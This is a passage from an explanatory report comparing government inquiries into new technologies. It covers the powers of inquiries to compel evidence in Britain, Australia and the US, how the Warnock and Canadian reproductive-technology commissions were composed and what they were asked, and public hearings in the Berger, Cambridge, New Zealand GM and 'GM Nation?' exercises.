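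The 9/11 Commission fared better because Congress wrote subpoena power into the 2002 statute that created it. Republicans and Democrats each had five of the ten seats. A subpoena needed either the agreement of the chair and vice chair or six votes, so neither party could issue one alone. The commission subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City, all of which had been slow to produce records. Congress granted this power after nearly 3,000 deaths but refused it to the oil spill commission after 11 deaths, so a commission on a technology that had hurt nobody could not count on getting it.

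A select committee of the House of Commons has the formal right to send for people and papers, but it has almost no way to punish those who refuse. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before a committee that was studying disinformation. The House admonished him the following year and did nothing more.

### Evidence that is hard to get

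Trade secrets matter more to an early inquiry than to most inquiries, because the information the panel wants may be what a company sells. In Britain confidentiality alone is no reason to withhold a document. The panel sees the document, and a restriction under section 19 can keep it from competitors. Australian commissioners can take evidence about a person's finances in private and can forbid publication. But under section 6D of the *Royal Commissions Act* no witness has to disclose "any secret process of manufacture". The phrase suits a factory, but a company would surely try to apply it to a cell line or a piece of software. The British rule lets a panel find out more, but relying on secret evidence weakens the panel's legitimacy, because it has to ask the public to trust conclusions it cannot fully explain.

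National security makes the same problem harder. After Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian defector, died of polonium poisoning in London, the coroner could not use secret intelligence in an inquest. In 2014 the government replaced the inquest with a statutory inquiry, whose chair heard the intelligence in closed sessions. The British government can still withhold documents from a statutory inquiry by claiming public interest immunity, as it can in a civil court. In Australia the government can designate a commission to receive intelligence. A witness before it cannot refuse to answer by citing a secrecy law, and does not break that law by answering, provided the evidence is given under procedures that the commission has agreed with the agency concerned or the government. The government must publish those agreements.

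Britain and Australia differ on self-incrimination. A witness at a British inquiry has the same protections as in a civil court and can refuse to give an answer that might lead to prosecution. Witnesses from the companies that had refurbished Grenfell Tower threatened to do this at the inquiry into the fire in 2020, so the attorney general promised that prosecutors would not use their oral evidence against them. An Australian witness must answer unless criminal charges or penalty proceedings over the same matter are already under way. Nobody can then use the answer against that person in a civil or criminal court, except in a prosecution for an offence against the act, such as lying to the inquiry. Few witnesses to an early inquiry will have committed crimes, but they may well fear being sued, as the scientists at Asilomar did after the lawyers spoke. The Australian rule removes that fear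 for individuals but not for companies.

Employees bound by confidentiality agreements, by contrast, may want to talk. The notes on section 21 describe a solution, in which a willing witness asks the chair for a formal notice and then discloses the information because the law requires it. The same method works when a statute forbids disclosure. But the chair has to know whom to ask, so somebody usually has to make a private approach first. In Australia, an employer who dismisses or penalises a worker for giving evidence commits an offence punishable by a year in prison. The offences in the British act cover attempts to stop evidence from reaching the panel but not retaliation afterwards, which is left to other laws.

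The largest gap is in the power to obtain evidence from abroad. Section 21 has no provision for serving a notice on someone in another country, and it covers only things that a person holds or has a right to hold. The British branch of a foreign company can truthfully reply that it neither holds its parent's files nor has a right to them. The two men suspected of poisoning Litvinenko stayed in Russia and never testified. Australian commissioners can take evidence on oath in another country only if the two governments have made arrangements, and only within that country's laws.

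The evidence an inquiry can obtain depends on which people and documents are inside the country. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined several invitations to appear before the Commons committee on disinformation, which could not compel him to come from California. In November 2018 the committee learned that the founder of a small American software firm that was suing Facebook was visiting London with internal Facebook documents, which a Californian court had sealed. An officer of the House went to the founder's hotel, and the committee obtained the documents. An inquiry cannot rely on such luck, but it can ask the government to make access to documents a condition of public contracts or research grants, much as the NIH used its grants to spread its rules on recombinant DNA.

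### The British duty of candour

The main change under way in Britain concerns officials rather than companies. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is better known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool football supporters and that the police tried to blame on the crowd. The bill would give public authorities and officials a legal duty of "candour and assistance" towards inquiries and inquests, and would make it a crime to breach that duty or to mislead the public, according to Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026).

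MPs approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a long dispute over whether it should cover the intelligence services. The government agreed that it would, with a "secure process" for sensitive material (Lawless, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, Associated Press, 2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords (Lawless, 2026; Civil Service World, *Duty of candour*, 2026). Lawless expected it to become law within weeks, but it was still a bill on 29 October, when PoliticsHome published the opinion article *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinised enough* (2026).

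The duty would help an early inquiry when the government knows something about a technology that the public does not, perhaps because a state laboratory has tested it. Officials would have to volunteer what they knew, so the panel would not need to guess which documents to request. The duty would do little to open a private developer's files, and a British inquiry would still need section 21 to obtain them.

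When a royal commission begins, the South Australian government often issues a "disposal freeze", which stops its agencies from destroying relevant records on their usual schedule, according to State Records of South Australia in *Royal Commissions and Commissions of Inquiry*. This protects official evidence before anyone asks for it. A freeze costs little, and an inquiry held before a technology does harm could also ask companies to agree to one.

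### The forms compared

| Form | Who appoints | Power to compel | Penalty for refusal | Reach abroad | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British departmental committee | Ministers | None | None | By invitation only | Two years for the Warnock Committee |
| British statutory inquiry | A minister | Witnesses, documents and objects | Up to 51 weeks in prison, a £1,000 fine, or court enforcement | No express power | Just over three years on average for all British inquiries since 1990 |
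| Australian federal royal commission | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | Witnesses and documents; search warrants for some | Up to two years in prison for each offence | Only by arrangement with the other country | From under one year to almost five |
| South Australian royal commission | The Governor, on the government's advice | Witnesses and documents | Fine or prison | Voluntary evidence | Letters patent usually set a date |
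| US commission created by statute | Congress decides who chooses the members | Only if the statute grants it | Contempt of court, where the statute allows subpoenas | Limited to what US courts can enforce | 20 months for the 9/11 Commission |
| US commission created by executive order | The president | None unless Congress adds it | None | By invitation only | Under eight months for the oil spill commission |
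| House of Commons select committee | The House of Commons | Formal right to summon people and papers | In practice, a reprimand | Only people who come to Britain | Several months to more than a year |

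## Choosing the members and the question they answer

Ministers choose an inquiry's members and set its question before it hears any witnesses. Even a panel with full power to demand documents will learn little if none of its members knows what to ask for, or if ministers have excluded the subject from its remit. Britain and Canada set up inquiries into the same technology seven years apart. British ministers gave a fairly narrow question to a philosopher and fifteen others. Canadian ministers gave a very wide one to a geneticist and six others, four of whom sued her and the government just over two years later.

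### An outsider in the chair

On 9 July 1982 Lady Saltoun asked in the House of Lords for an inquiry into IVF, according to Hansard, and the government set one up that month. British governments had long chosen scientists or doctors to lead such reviews. This time officials at the Department of Health and Social Security wanted an "outside chairman", according to *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*. They chose Warnock, an Oxford philosopher who had already led a government inquiry into the education of children with special needs. The academic lawyer Ian Kennedy, who had been campaigning for outsiders to have a say over medicine, saw the appointment as a sign of progress.

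Warnock told scientists in *New Scientist* in 1984 that they stood to gain too. She wrote that researchers had no reason to solve a moral dilemma by themselves, and that outside scrutiny would assure the public that "no nameless horrors" were going on in laboratories. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (1985), she reported that many scientists agreed, wanted to share the burden of deciding what was acceptable, and feared private prosecutions. An outsider as chair therefore suited both the government, which was under pressure from the press, and the scientists it meant to regulate.

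Six of the sixteen members were doctors, including the obstetricians Josephine Barnes and Malcolm Macnaughton. A seventh, Anne McLaren, was a research biologist who studied mammalian embryos. The other nine, a narrow majority, came from outside medicine and science and included two lawyers, two social workers, a theologian and the chair of a Welsh health authority.

The members' professions were a poor guide to their opinions. The three who opposed all research on embryos were a neurologist, John Marshall, and the two social workers. Wendy Greengross, one of the two who wanted the law to allow surrogacy under licence, was a general practitioner. A minister cannot count on getting a spread of moral views by picking one person from each profession.

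Neither Robert Edwards nor Patrick Steptoe, the scientist and the surgeon behind Louise Brown's birth, sat on the committee. Edwards believed researchers could use embryos in whatever way most benefited other people, provided the embryos felt no pain. Because he was not a member, the committee could treat this as one argument among several. Ministers also appointed no one to represent infertile patients.

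The choice of members for the Warnock committee mattered because nobody outside the committee could check how they used the evidence. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, they considered evidence from about 300 expert individuals and organisations and 695 letters and submissions from the public, but never published it or showed how it had affected their recommendations. Warnock admitted that she had no satisfactory answer to people who asked "why those individuals? Why that chairman?"

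### A question that left out abortion

According to Hansard, the members had to study recent and potential developments in human fertilisation and embryology, consider their "social, ethical and legal implications", and recommend what policies and safeguards should apply.

The committee's remit excluded abortion. Warnock wrote that it was not strictly the members' business to point out when a recommendation seemed to conflict with abortion law, though they did so once in a footnote. The exclusion left an obvious gap, since British law let doctors end pregnancies far more advanced than any embryo in a laboratory dish. But the committee had only two years, and a debate on abortion could have used up most of them. When MPs passed the 1990 act, they also used it to change the time limit for abortion.

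The instruction to make recommendations also shaped the answers. Warnock thought it pointless to propose a law that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce, and some members found it hard to give up their ideals in this way. Some people regarded donor insemination as a form of adultery, for example, but a woman could do it at home without a doctor, so enforcing a ban would have meant searching private houses for evidence. A ban would also have driven the practice underground, where nobody would screen donors for inherited disease, so the committee proposed licensing it instead.

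Most members thought surrogacy wrong in itself but did not want to make the surrogate mother a criminal. They reserved the criminal law for agencies and other commercial go-betweens. An inquiry asked only to say what was right might have condemned both practices or neither.

The members also had trouble with the word "ethical". At first some of them, especially the doctors, doubted that they should express moral opinions and wanted to keep to professional ethics. Others kept asking when life begins. Warnock thought a philosopher was useful here because she could show them that the biological answer would not settle how to treat an embryo. She added that this was "often very tiresome for the members".

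### Moral experts and divided committees

The philosopher Peter Singer and his co-author Deane Wells thought governments should choose members for their skill in ethics. In *The Reproductive Revolution* (1984), which Warnock's essay discusses, they complained that ethics committees reach vague conclusions and make concessions and then withdraw them. They wanted members who could reason well, understood moral concepts and the main ethical theories, and could learn the relevant facts.

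Warnock replied that these supposed moral experts sounded like reasonably bright people who had taken a first-year course in moral philosophy. She argued that the only reason to call them experts would be to make everyone else accept their conclusions without question, and that nobody would accept them that way on matters of birth and family. She also said that experts would disagree with one another, because people who know the same theories still have different moral feelings.

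Her reply is convincing on legitimacy, because a vote by a panel of philosophers will not change the minds of people who think embryo research is killing. It is less convincing on the quality of the work, and she conceded that a committee whose members had all studied ethics would have avoided much "uphill clarification". Having one philosopher in the chair was an easy way to get part of that benefit.

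Warnock thought ministers had probably hoped the committee would tell them with one clear voice what was right. "In this we failed, and rightly so", she wrote, because a committee without divisions would have been unrepresentative and might have seemed biased. On embryo research, nobody wanted unregulated work, and there was no halfway position between limited research and none, so the committee had to recommend what most of its members thought right. The minority published their dissents in the report, which gave opponents in Parliament something to quote but also showed people who rejected the recommendation that someone on the committee had argued their case.

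### Adding public members to a committee of scientists

The NIH began with specialists and brought in other people later. It set up the RAC on 7 October 1974, according to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, within three months of the Berg letter. Its early members were nearly all scientists, which made sense while the main task was to estimate hazards. But the RAC was also advising on risks to people outside laboratories, and critics complained in 1976 that the public had too little say.

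In 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, ordered the NIH to expand the committee to include people who were not scientists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested because they feared that lay members would not understand the science. One of the lay members, the former congressman Ray Thornton, later became the committee's chair. Britain's GMAG had included trade unionists and representatives of the public from its first meeting in 1976.

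The protesters' fear was largely misplaced. The NIH kept relaxing its rules with public members on the committee. The subjects the committee discussed changed more. In the 1980s it took up human gene therapy, which Baltimore had kept off the agenda at Asilomar, and an ethicist, LeRoy Walters, led the group that did the work. The new members were not the only reason for this change, because doctors were by then much closer to trying the treatment.

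Congress had tried a mixed membership earlier, for a commission on research with human subjects that sat from 1974 to 1978. Its eleven members were five scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and a social worker, according to the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995). An obstetrician, Kenneth Ryan, chaired it, which shows that a government can appoint a doctor as chair without giving the profession a majority. Congress also chose the topics, which left the members less to argue about.

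### The Canadian royal commission

Canadian feminists thought that the Warnock Committee and similar inquiries in Australia and Ontario had neglected what new reproductive technologies might do to women. They formed a coalition to demand a royal commission, according to Daley's *The Politics of "Choice"* (2011). Maureen McTeer, a lawyer appointed to the commission, writes in *The Federal Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies* that the coalition gave the government a draft mandate and suggested about forty people as members, none of whom the government appointed.

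Prime Minister Brian Mulroney's government created the Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies in October 1989, with a budget of 24.7 million Canadian dollars. Patricia Baird, a paediatrician and professor of medical genetics, chaired it. Its mandate had six headings, which included the causes and prevention of infertility, prenatal testing, fetal tissue transplants, surrogacy, court intervention in births, the rights of donors and children, and the patenting and sale of embryos. The Warnock Committee had not addressed most of these subjects.

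Seven people could not master all that, so they had to commission research. More than 300 researchers from over 70 disciplines took part, according to the Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies' *Proceed with Care* (1993). The commissioners fought over who would commission the studies, because whoever did would have great influence over the conclusions.

Four of the seven commissioners, McTeer, the sociologist Louise Vandelac, the lawyer Martin Hébert and the physician Bruce Hatfield, complained that Baird made important decisions alone. They wanted to see the research plan, the budget and the list of contracts, and they asked for meetings without staff present, which Baird refused. In June 1990 they wrote to Paul Tellier, the head of the federal civil service. Two months later the government transferred the commissioners' powers to Baird and appointed two more members, Bartha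 Maria Knoppers and Susan McCutcheon, as Boivin describes in *De la scientificité dans les processus de prise de décision politique* (2008). With nine members, the four no longer had a majority. Hébert said that no Canadian government had before stripped commissioners of powers the law gave them.

On 6 December 1991 four of the commissioners sued the government and Baird. Ten days later the government dismissed all four, "to ensure the continued viability of the Commission". Parliament had just risen for Christmas, so MPs could not debate the decision for weeks. The lawsuit collapsed because it relied on the plaintiffs' rights as commissioners, and they no longer held that office.

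Most of this account comes from one side of the dispute. Boivin relies heavily on press interviews with the dissenters, and Daley draws on a book of essays by critics and anonymous staff. Daley also reports that the four had boycotted meetings until the commission lacked a quorum, and a government could reasonably decide it had to restart the work. The complaint about secrecy is better supported. The Social Science Federation of Canada, which represented some 15,000 researchers, repeatedly asked for the list of contracts and never received it. Its president knew of no social, ethical or legal study that the commission had ordered from the federation's members. The commission eventually published 15 volumes of research, including work on ethics, law and the social sciences, but by then the federation had publicly questioned its integrity.

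The five remaining members were Baird, Knoppers, McCutcheon, the philosopher of religion Grace Jantzen, and Suzanne Rozell Scorsone, an anthropologist who spoke for the Catholic Archdiocese of Toronto on family matters. The commission had lost its only men and its only practising physician. Daley adds that nobody from Quebec was left, although Knoppers taught law in Montreal. The National Action Committee on the Status of Women, the main feminist umbrella group, urged its members to boycott the inquiry it had helped to bring about.

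That group did not speak for all women either. Many infertile women wanted IVF and feared that the feminist position would take away their chance of treatment, and some left the movement over it. Neither infertile women nor disabled women, who worried about genetic screening, had a representative on the commission. The feminist coalition had wanted a commission that took women's interests seriously, but those interests conflicted over IVF.

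### From the 1993 report to the Supreme Court

The commission missed three deadlines and reported in November 1993. *Reproductive Technologies*, a summary written for Parliament, counts 293 recommendations in the report's 1,275 pages. The commissioners called for criminal bans on cloning research, animal-human hybrids, the sale of eggs, sperm and embryos, and paid surrogacy. They wanted a national body to license everything else, including embryo research up to 14 days.

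Critics found the report narrowly medical, and one journalist said it resembled the Warnock report of ten years before. The political scientist Francesca Scala concluded that on embryo research the commissioners had sided with the Canadian Bar Association and the Medical Research Council. The verdict is a little harsh, because the commissioners also wanted clinics to offer donor insemination to single and lesbian women, and they strongly emphasized preventing infertility. They also proposed a regulator with a broader membership than the commission itself had ever had. It would have twelve members, normally at least half of them women, and would include the perspectives of disabled people, infertile people and racial minorities.

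Parliament took until 2004 to pass the *Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, which followed the recommendations very closely, according to TheCourt.ca. It created a federal agency, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada. Quebec objected that health care belonged to the provinces, and in June 2008 its Court of Appeal agreed that much of the act was unconstitutional.

The federal government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on 22 December 2010 in *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010). The judges had to decide whether the disputed sections protected morality, safety and public health, a federal responsibility, or regulated medical practice, as Baylis explains in *Supreme Court of Canada Decision on the Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2011). They split 4-4-1. The power to regulate clinics and embryo research went to the provinces, according to JURIST's *Canada high court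 strikes down sections of federal fertility law* (2010). A few contested sections survived, including rules on donors' consent, and Quebec had never challenged the bans on cloning and paid surrogacy. In its 2012 budget, the federal government announced it would close the agency.

The commission's central proposal, a single national licensing system, failed in court 17 years after the commission reported. The commissioners had seen the question of which government had the power to create one, and had answered it confidently: "Only the federal government can set up such a system". Vandelac had warned in 1994 that several recommendations were constitutionally unrealistic. Four of the nine judges sided with the federal government, so the commissioners' view was defensible but risky. The federal cabinet alone had appointed them and written their mandate, which asked what safeguards Canada needed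 but not which government could impose them. If the provinces had helped to choose the members, somebody would probably have raised the matter before the report was written.

### Members with something at stake

People who understand a new technology well usually have a stake in it. Warnock and her colleagues wanted their proposed licensing body to include lay people with no financial interest in the research. Their own committee, however, had members with professional ties to the field. McLaren directed a unit of the Medical Research Council and Macnaughton was a leading figure in the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, and those two bodies later ran the voluntary licensing scheme. Without people like them, the other members would have relied on witnesses for every fact about embryos.

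A financial interest is easier to deal with than a professional outlook, because members can declare it and a minister can refuse to appoint anyone who would profit from a particular answer. Britain appointed specialists but kept them in the minority and gave the chair to someone else. In Canada, Baird, a medical geneticist, chaired an inquiry that covered prenatal genetic testing, and after August 1990 she also held the powers of all the commissioners. She may have been fair, but critics could not check while the contracts stayed secret.

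## Hearing the public: three inquiries compared

The Canadian commission on reproductive technologies kept its research contracts secret, so outsiders could judge its work only after the commission had finished. Public hearings let outsiders follow an inquiry while its members can still change their minds. Hearings also bring in facts that officials lack, from people who live near a project. Questioning experts in person can expose weak claims that looked solid in a written brief. People who have had their say may accept a result they dislike, though that depends a good deal on how the inquiry treated them.

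Thomas Berger, a Canadian judge, heard evidence on a northern gas pipeline in the 1970s. Around the same time, seven residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, questioned scientists about recombinant DNA. In 2000, New Zealand asked a royal commission to examine the whole subject of genetic modification.

### The Berger Inquiry

American companies found oil on the north coast of Alaska in 1968 and needed a way to get it south. *The Origins and Legacy of the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry* (2025), a history from NiCHE, a network of environmental historians, explains that Canadian officials worried about tankers off their coasts and suggested a land route through the Yukon and along the Mackenzie Valley. Two groups of companies, Canadian Arctic Gas and Foothills Pipe Lines, then submitted rival plans for a natural gas pipeline there. In March 1974 the federal government appointed Berger to examine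 how a pipeline would affect the north.

Pipelines were familiar, but this one raised a new engineering problem. The companies planned to bury the pipe and chill the gas to avoid thawing the frozen ground. Where the ground was not frozen, the cold pipe would freeze it, and freezing soil can swell and push a pipe out of place, a process called frost heave.

Berger held both formal and community hearings. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission*, the formal hearings began in March 1975, and companies, Indigenous organisations and environmental groups called expert witnesses and cross-examined each other's. From April 1975 to November 1976, Berger also held hearings in communities along the route, where witnesses could speak in their own languages through interpreters. The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry's *Transcripts of Community Hearings* fill 77 volumes. At Norman Wells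 in August 1975, Berger began by explaining who he was, what the two companies wanted to build and why he had come (Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry, 1975).

The inquiry heard 300 experts at its formal hearings and almost 1,000 northerners in 35 communities (Berger 1977, *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland*). Fourteen groups took part throughout, and the inquiry produced more than 40,000 pages of testimony at a cost of 5.3 million Canadian dollars, according to the University of British Columbia's *The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry*. Some of the money went to groups that could not otherwise have paid for lawyers and experts. Without it, few of the companies' opponents would have been able to understand their engineering studies.

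Questioning exposed weaknesses in those studies. Berger wrote that the companies kept fundamentally changing their plans for controlling frost heave, and that the methods were getting more complicated. He also doubted that Arctic Gas could finish its work across the northern Yukon in winter, as it had promised, and thought that summer construction would do severe damage. He advised the government not to approve a route unconditionally or guarantee any loans until these problems were resolved.

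The Territorial Council, which claimed to speak for all northerners, supported the pipeline, while native organisations, which claimed to speak for native people, opposed it unless the government first settled their land claims. Berger could not tell from Ottawa which of them to believe, so he held community hearings and asked people directly. Businessmen in Yellowknife told him they favoured the pipeline, but in a distant native village almost everyone was against it. At Old Crow, the only community in the northern Yukon, everybody who spoke to him feared that the pipeline would destroy the village.

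Berger concluded that no pipeline should ever cross the northern Yukon, where a herd of at least 110,000 caribou calved. He proposed a wilderness park there, a bird sanctuary across the outer Mackenzie Delta and a whale sanctuary in the bay beside it. He thought a pipeline could eventually be built safely down the valley, but recommended waiting ten years so that governments could settle native claims. The Sahtú Renewable Resources Board's *The Inquiry Film* links to a later essay explaining his reasons.

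Ottawa turned down the Arctic Gas plan in 1977 and backed a route along the Alaska Highway, but the companies never built the northern part of it. In 1984 the government created a national park in the northern Yukon. Most native peoples along the valley signed land claim agreements in the 1980s and 1990s, and when oil companies proposed a new Mackenzie pipeline in the 2000s, a native-owned company was a partner. The partners abandoned that project in 2017 because gas had become too cheap. Berger assumed that southern industry would eventually need the gas, and so far he has been wrong. But a delay is much easier to reverse than a pipeline through a calving ground.

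The inquiry had more influence on procedure. Later environmental reviews copied its community hearings, interpreters and funding for participants, according to IsumaTV's *The immediate and lasting impact of the inquiry*. The political scientist Frances Abele adds that many of the activists drawn into the inquiry later held positions of power in the north.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

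In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. After a local weekly published an exposé, the Cambridge city council held two hearings before overflowing audiences, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a ban. At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two strictest of the four containment levels in the new NIH rules. It also voted to set up a review board.

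The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. In an August 1976 letter, Sullivan told the council that he had rejected this idea because it would encourage antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He appointed seven residents instead. According to the local news outlet Cambridge Day, they included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development, and none of the seven had ever done biological research.

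The board met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Cambridge hardly needed a fund like Berger's, because distinguished critics, including the Harvard Nobel laureate George Wald, already lived and worked in the city. Even so, Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research made the more polished case and that the existing data supported them.

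In December 1976 the board unanimously found that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council turned the board's proposals into law in February 1977. The ordinance (City of Cambridge, 1977) required each institution to write a manual of its procedures and train all laboratory staff in preventing accidents. A new city Biohazards Committee reviewed the manuals.

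Although the extra safeguards were modest, the board's seven amateurs had a real choice about whether to endorse what federal experts had already decided, since the mayor wanted a ban and the council had already stopped some experiments by a single vote. Even Vellucci voted for the ordinance, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that this made the decision unanimous. Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the other side of the argument, both praised the board to The Harvard Crimson. Wald thought it had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself".

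The result was more legitimate than Asilomar's, because the people who lost the argument said publicly that they had received a fair hearing. The board had advantages that a national inquiry would lack. Its members lived near the laboratories, so nobody could accuse them of accepting risks on someone else's behalf. They also had a narrow question about a few kinds of experiment, and didn't have to decide whether genetic engineering was a good thing.

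Other cities soon imitated the ordinance. *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that officials in neighbouring Somerville based their draft on the Cambridge and Waltham ordinances but made it more restrictive. McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, reported that the Cambridge council revived the board in 1980 to study the use of recombinant DNA in commercial manufacturing. The board had been dormant for three years, but recalling its members was much easier than starting again with a new public dispute.

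### New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification

New Zealand's inquiry was much broader. In May 2000 the government appointed a royal commission to set out the country's options for dealing with genetic modification and recommend changes to law and policy. Scoop's *About the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification* lists its members: Thomas Eichelbaum, a retired chief justice, who chaired it; Jacqueline Allan, a doctor; Jean Fleming, a scientist; and Richard Randerson, a bishop.

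The formal hearings resembled a trial. Organisations that the commission recognised as "interested persons" presented evidence, faced cross-examination and could submit evidence rebutting one another, according to the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification's *Report Appendix 1*. The commission also held public meetings and hui (Māori assemblies) in places from Whangarei to Christchurch. By the time the formal hearings closed in March 2001, the members had heard about 330 people in 58 days, according to Scoop's *Formal Hearings Concluded Today* (2001). Later accounts put the number at about 400. More than 10,000 members of the public sent written submissions, most of them hostile to genetic modification.

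The commissioners reported on 27 July 2001 and made 49 recommendations. They summed up their approach as "preserving opportunities". The Ministry for the Environment's *Current controls in New Zealand and the Royal Commission's recommendations* (2001) explains that this meant using the technology selectively and carefully, and rejecting both a ban and unrestricted use. Most people they had consulted were comfortable with medical uses, but many strongly opposed other uses, especially in food and crops. The commissioners generally approved of the existing controls and proposed several new bodies, including a bioethics council.

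Helen Clark, the prime minister, called New Zealand's inquiry into genetic modification the widest that any country had held. But Jeanette Fitzsimons, co-leader of the Green Party, argued in Scoop's *Preserving opportunities* (2001) that the report closed off the option of staying free of genetically modified crops, and with it the advantage that New Zealand's exporters had in some markets. She had a point. A country that refuses a crop can allow it later, but a country that allows one may be unable to remove it once it has spread, a difference that the word "preserving" obscured.

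Her forecast of a quick path to the field was wrong. In October 2001 the government announced a two-year moratorium on commercial releases, which ended in October 2003, and no farmer has grown a genetically modified crop commercially since then. The commissioners had wanted selective use, and a legal route existed, but it was so demanding that Monique Steele (2026), in *Political parties negotiate on controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls*, calls the result an effective 30-year ban outside the laboratory.

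The bioethics council, Toi te Taiao, began work in 2002, and a new government abolished it in 2009. After that, nobody had a standing duty to discuss the moral and cultural questions that had taken up much of the hearings. These questions came up again in late 2024, when the government introduced a Gene Technology Bill to relax the law. Critics quoted in AgScience's *Gene tech law rewrite has a gaping ethics gap* complained that the bill did not deal with Māori intellectual property or animal welfare, and that local councils would lose the right to exclude modified organisms.

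The public sent 15,000 submissions on the bill, and most opposed it. A parliamentary committee recommended in October 2025 that it proceed, but New Zealand First, one of the three governing parties, withheld its support and asked for stronger protections. ACT, another governing party, objected to a proposed Māori advisory committee. The New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2026) page lists the second reading as the next stage, and Steele reported that it had no confirmed date in May 2026. Parliament rose in September with more than 60 bills unfinished, according to News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse unless the next parliament revives them.

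Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reports that neither bloc won a majority in the election on 7 November, and that the governing parties now need the support of the small Opportunity Party. Twenty-five years after the commission reported, New Zealand still has the strict law that the commissioners broadly approved, and New Zealanders are still having the same argument over crops.

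The 15,000 submissions don't prove that New Zealanders' views have stayed the same, because people who write to a committee are seldom typical of the population. The AgScience article describes gene technology as far less controversial than it used to be, and that could be true despite the submissions.

### "GM Nation?" and the problem of counting

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", on whether to allow farmers to grow genetically modified crops commercially. The debate included public meetings around the country, and anyone could fill in a questionnaire on paper or online. Ministers promised to consider the public's views along with those of their expert advisers, according to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*. The responses were overwhelmingly hostile to the crops.

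The organisers suspected that the people who came forward would have unusually strong opinions, so they also recruited ten discussion groups, mostly of people with no involvement in the subject. Each group met twice to let the organisers compare its views with those of the volunteers, according to The Open University's course material. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) reports a larger comparison by independent evaluators, which compares more than 36,000 questionnaires from the debate with a survey of the general public. Interviewers carried out that survey in the homes of a representative sample of 1,363 people between July and September 2003, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*.

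The debate had exaggerated how strongly the public opposed the crops. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reported that Tom Horlick-Jones, who led the evaluation, and his colleagues nevertheless called the debate an important experiment in public engagement. The survey did not find the public enthusiastic either, and 79% of the sample wanted organisations separate from government to regulate genetically modified food.

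A sample of 1,363 people was a better guide to national opinion than 36,000 volunteers because the interviewers chose whom to ask. More volunteers would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. But a survey records what people think before they have spent much time on a subject. The seven members of the Cambridge board could not represent the city statistically, but after 100 hours of work they could give reasons for their conclusion, and other residents could check those reasons.

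| | Who weighed the evidence | Who was heard | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger Inquiry | One judge | 300 experts and almost 1,000 northerners | No pipeline in the northern Yukon; a ten-year delay in the valley | No Mackenzie pipeline |
| Cambridge board | Seven lay residents | At least 35 witnesses | Research allowed with extra safeguards | A city ordinance within two months |
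| New Zealand commission | A retired judge and three others | 330 to 400 people, and over 10,000 written submissions | Selective use with care | Almost no use outside laboratories |
| "GM Nation?" | Ministers, afterwards | Over 36,000 questionnaires | Strong opposition, overstated | One crop approved, but never grown commercially |

A hearing is for collecting facts and arguments, and one witness may be enough to establish a fact or make an argument. If a hunter knows where caribou calve, it doesn't matter how many other people know it. An inquiry that also needs to know how many people hold an opinion should commission a survey, never rely on the number of letters it received. The New Zealand commissioners were therefore entitled to recommend something that most of the letter writers opposed. They still had a duty to answer those people's arguments, and their answer about the difficulty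 of reversing a release did not satisfy the Greens.

### How a token exercise shows

An organiser can hold hearings with no intention of learning from them. *Analysis of a normative framework* (Rowe, 2008) describes the standards that the evaluators used for "GM Nation?", and several help to identify such hearings. They include whether people took part early enough, whether they had the resources to do it properly, and whether their contribution could influence the decision.

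Berger heard evidence before the government had chosen a route or a company, so a refusal was still possible. "GM Nation?" came when many people already believed that ministers meant to approve the crops. European law also limited ministers' grounds for refusal, mainly to evidence of harm to health or the environment. In March 2004 they approved one type of genetically modified maize and rejected modified beet and oilseed rape, after field trials had shown that growing those two crops harmed wildlife. The trials would probably have produced the same decision without any debate. The maker of the maize withdrew it within weeks, saying that the government's conditions made it uneconomic.

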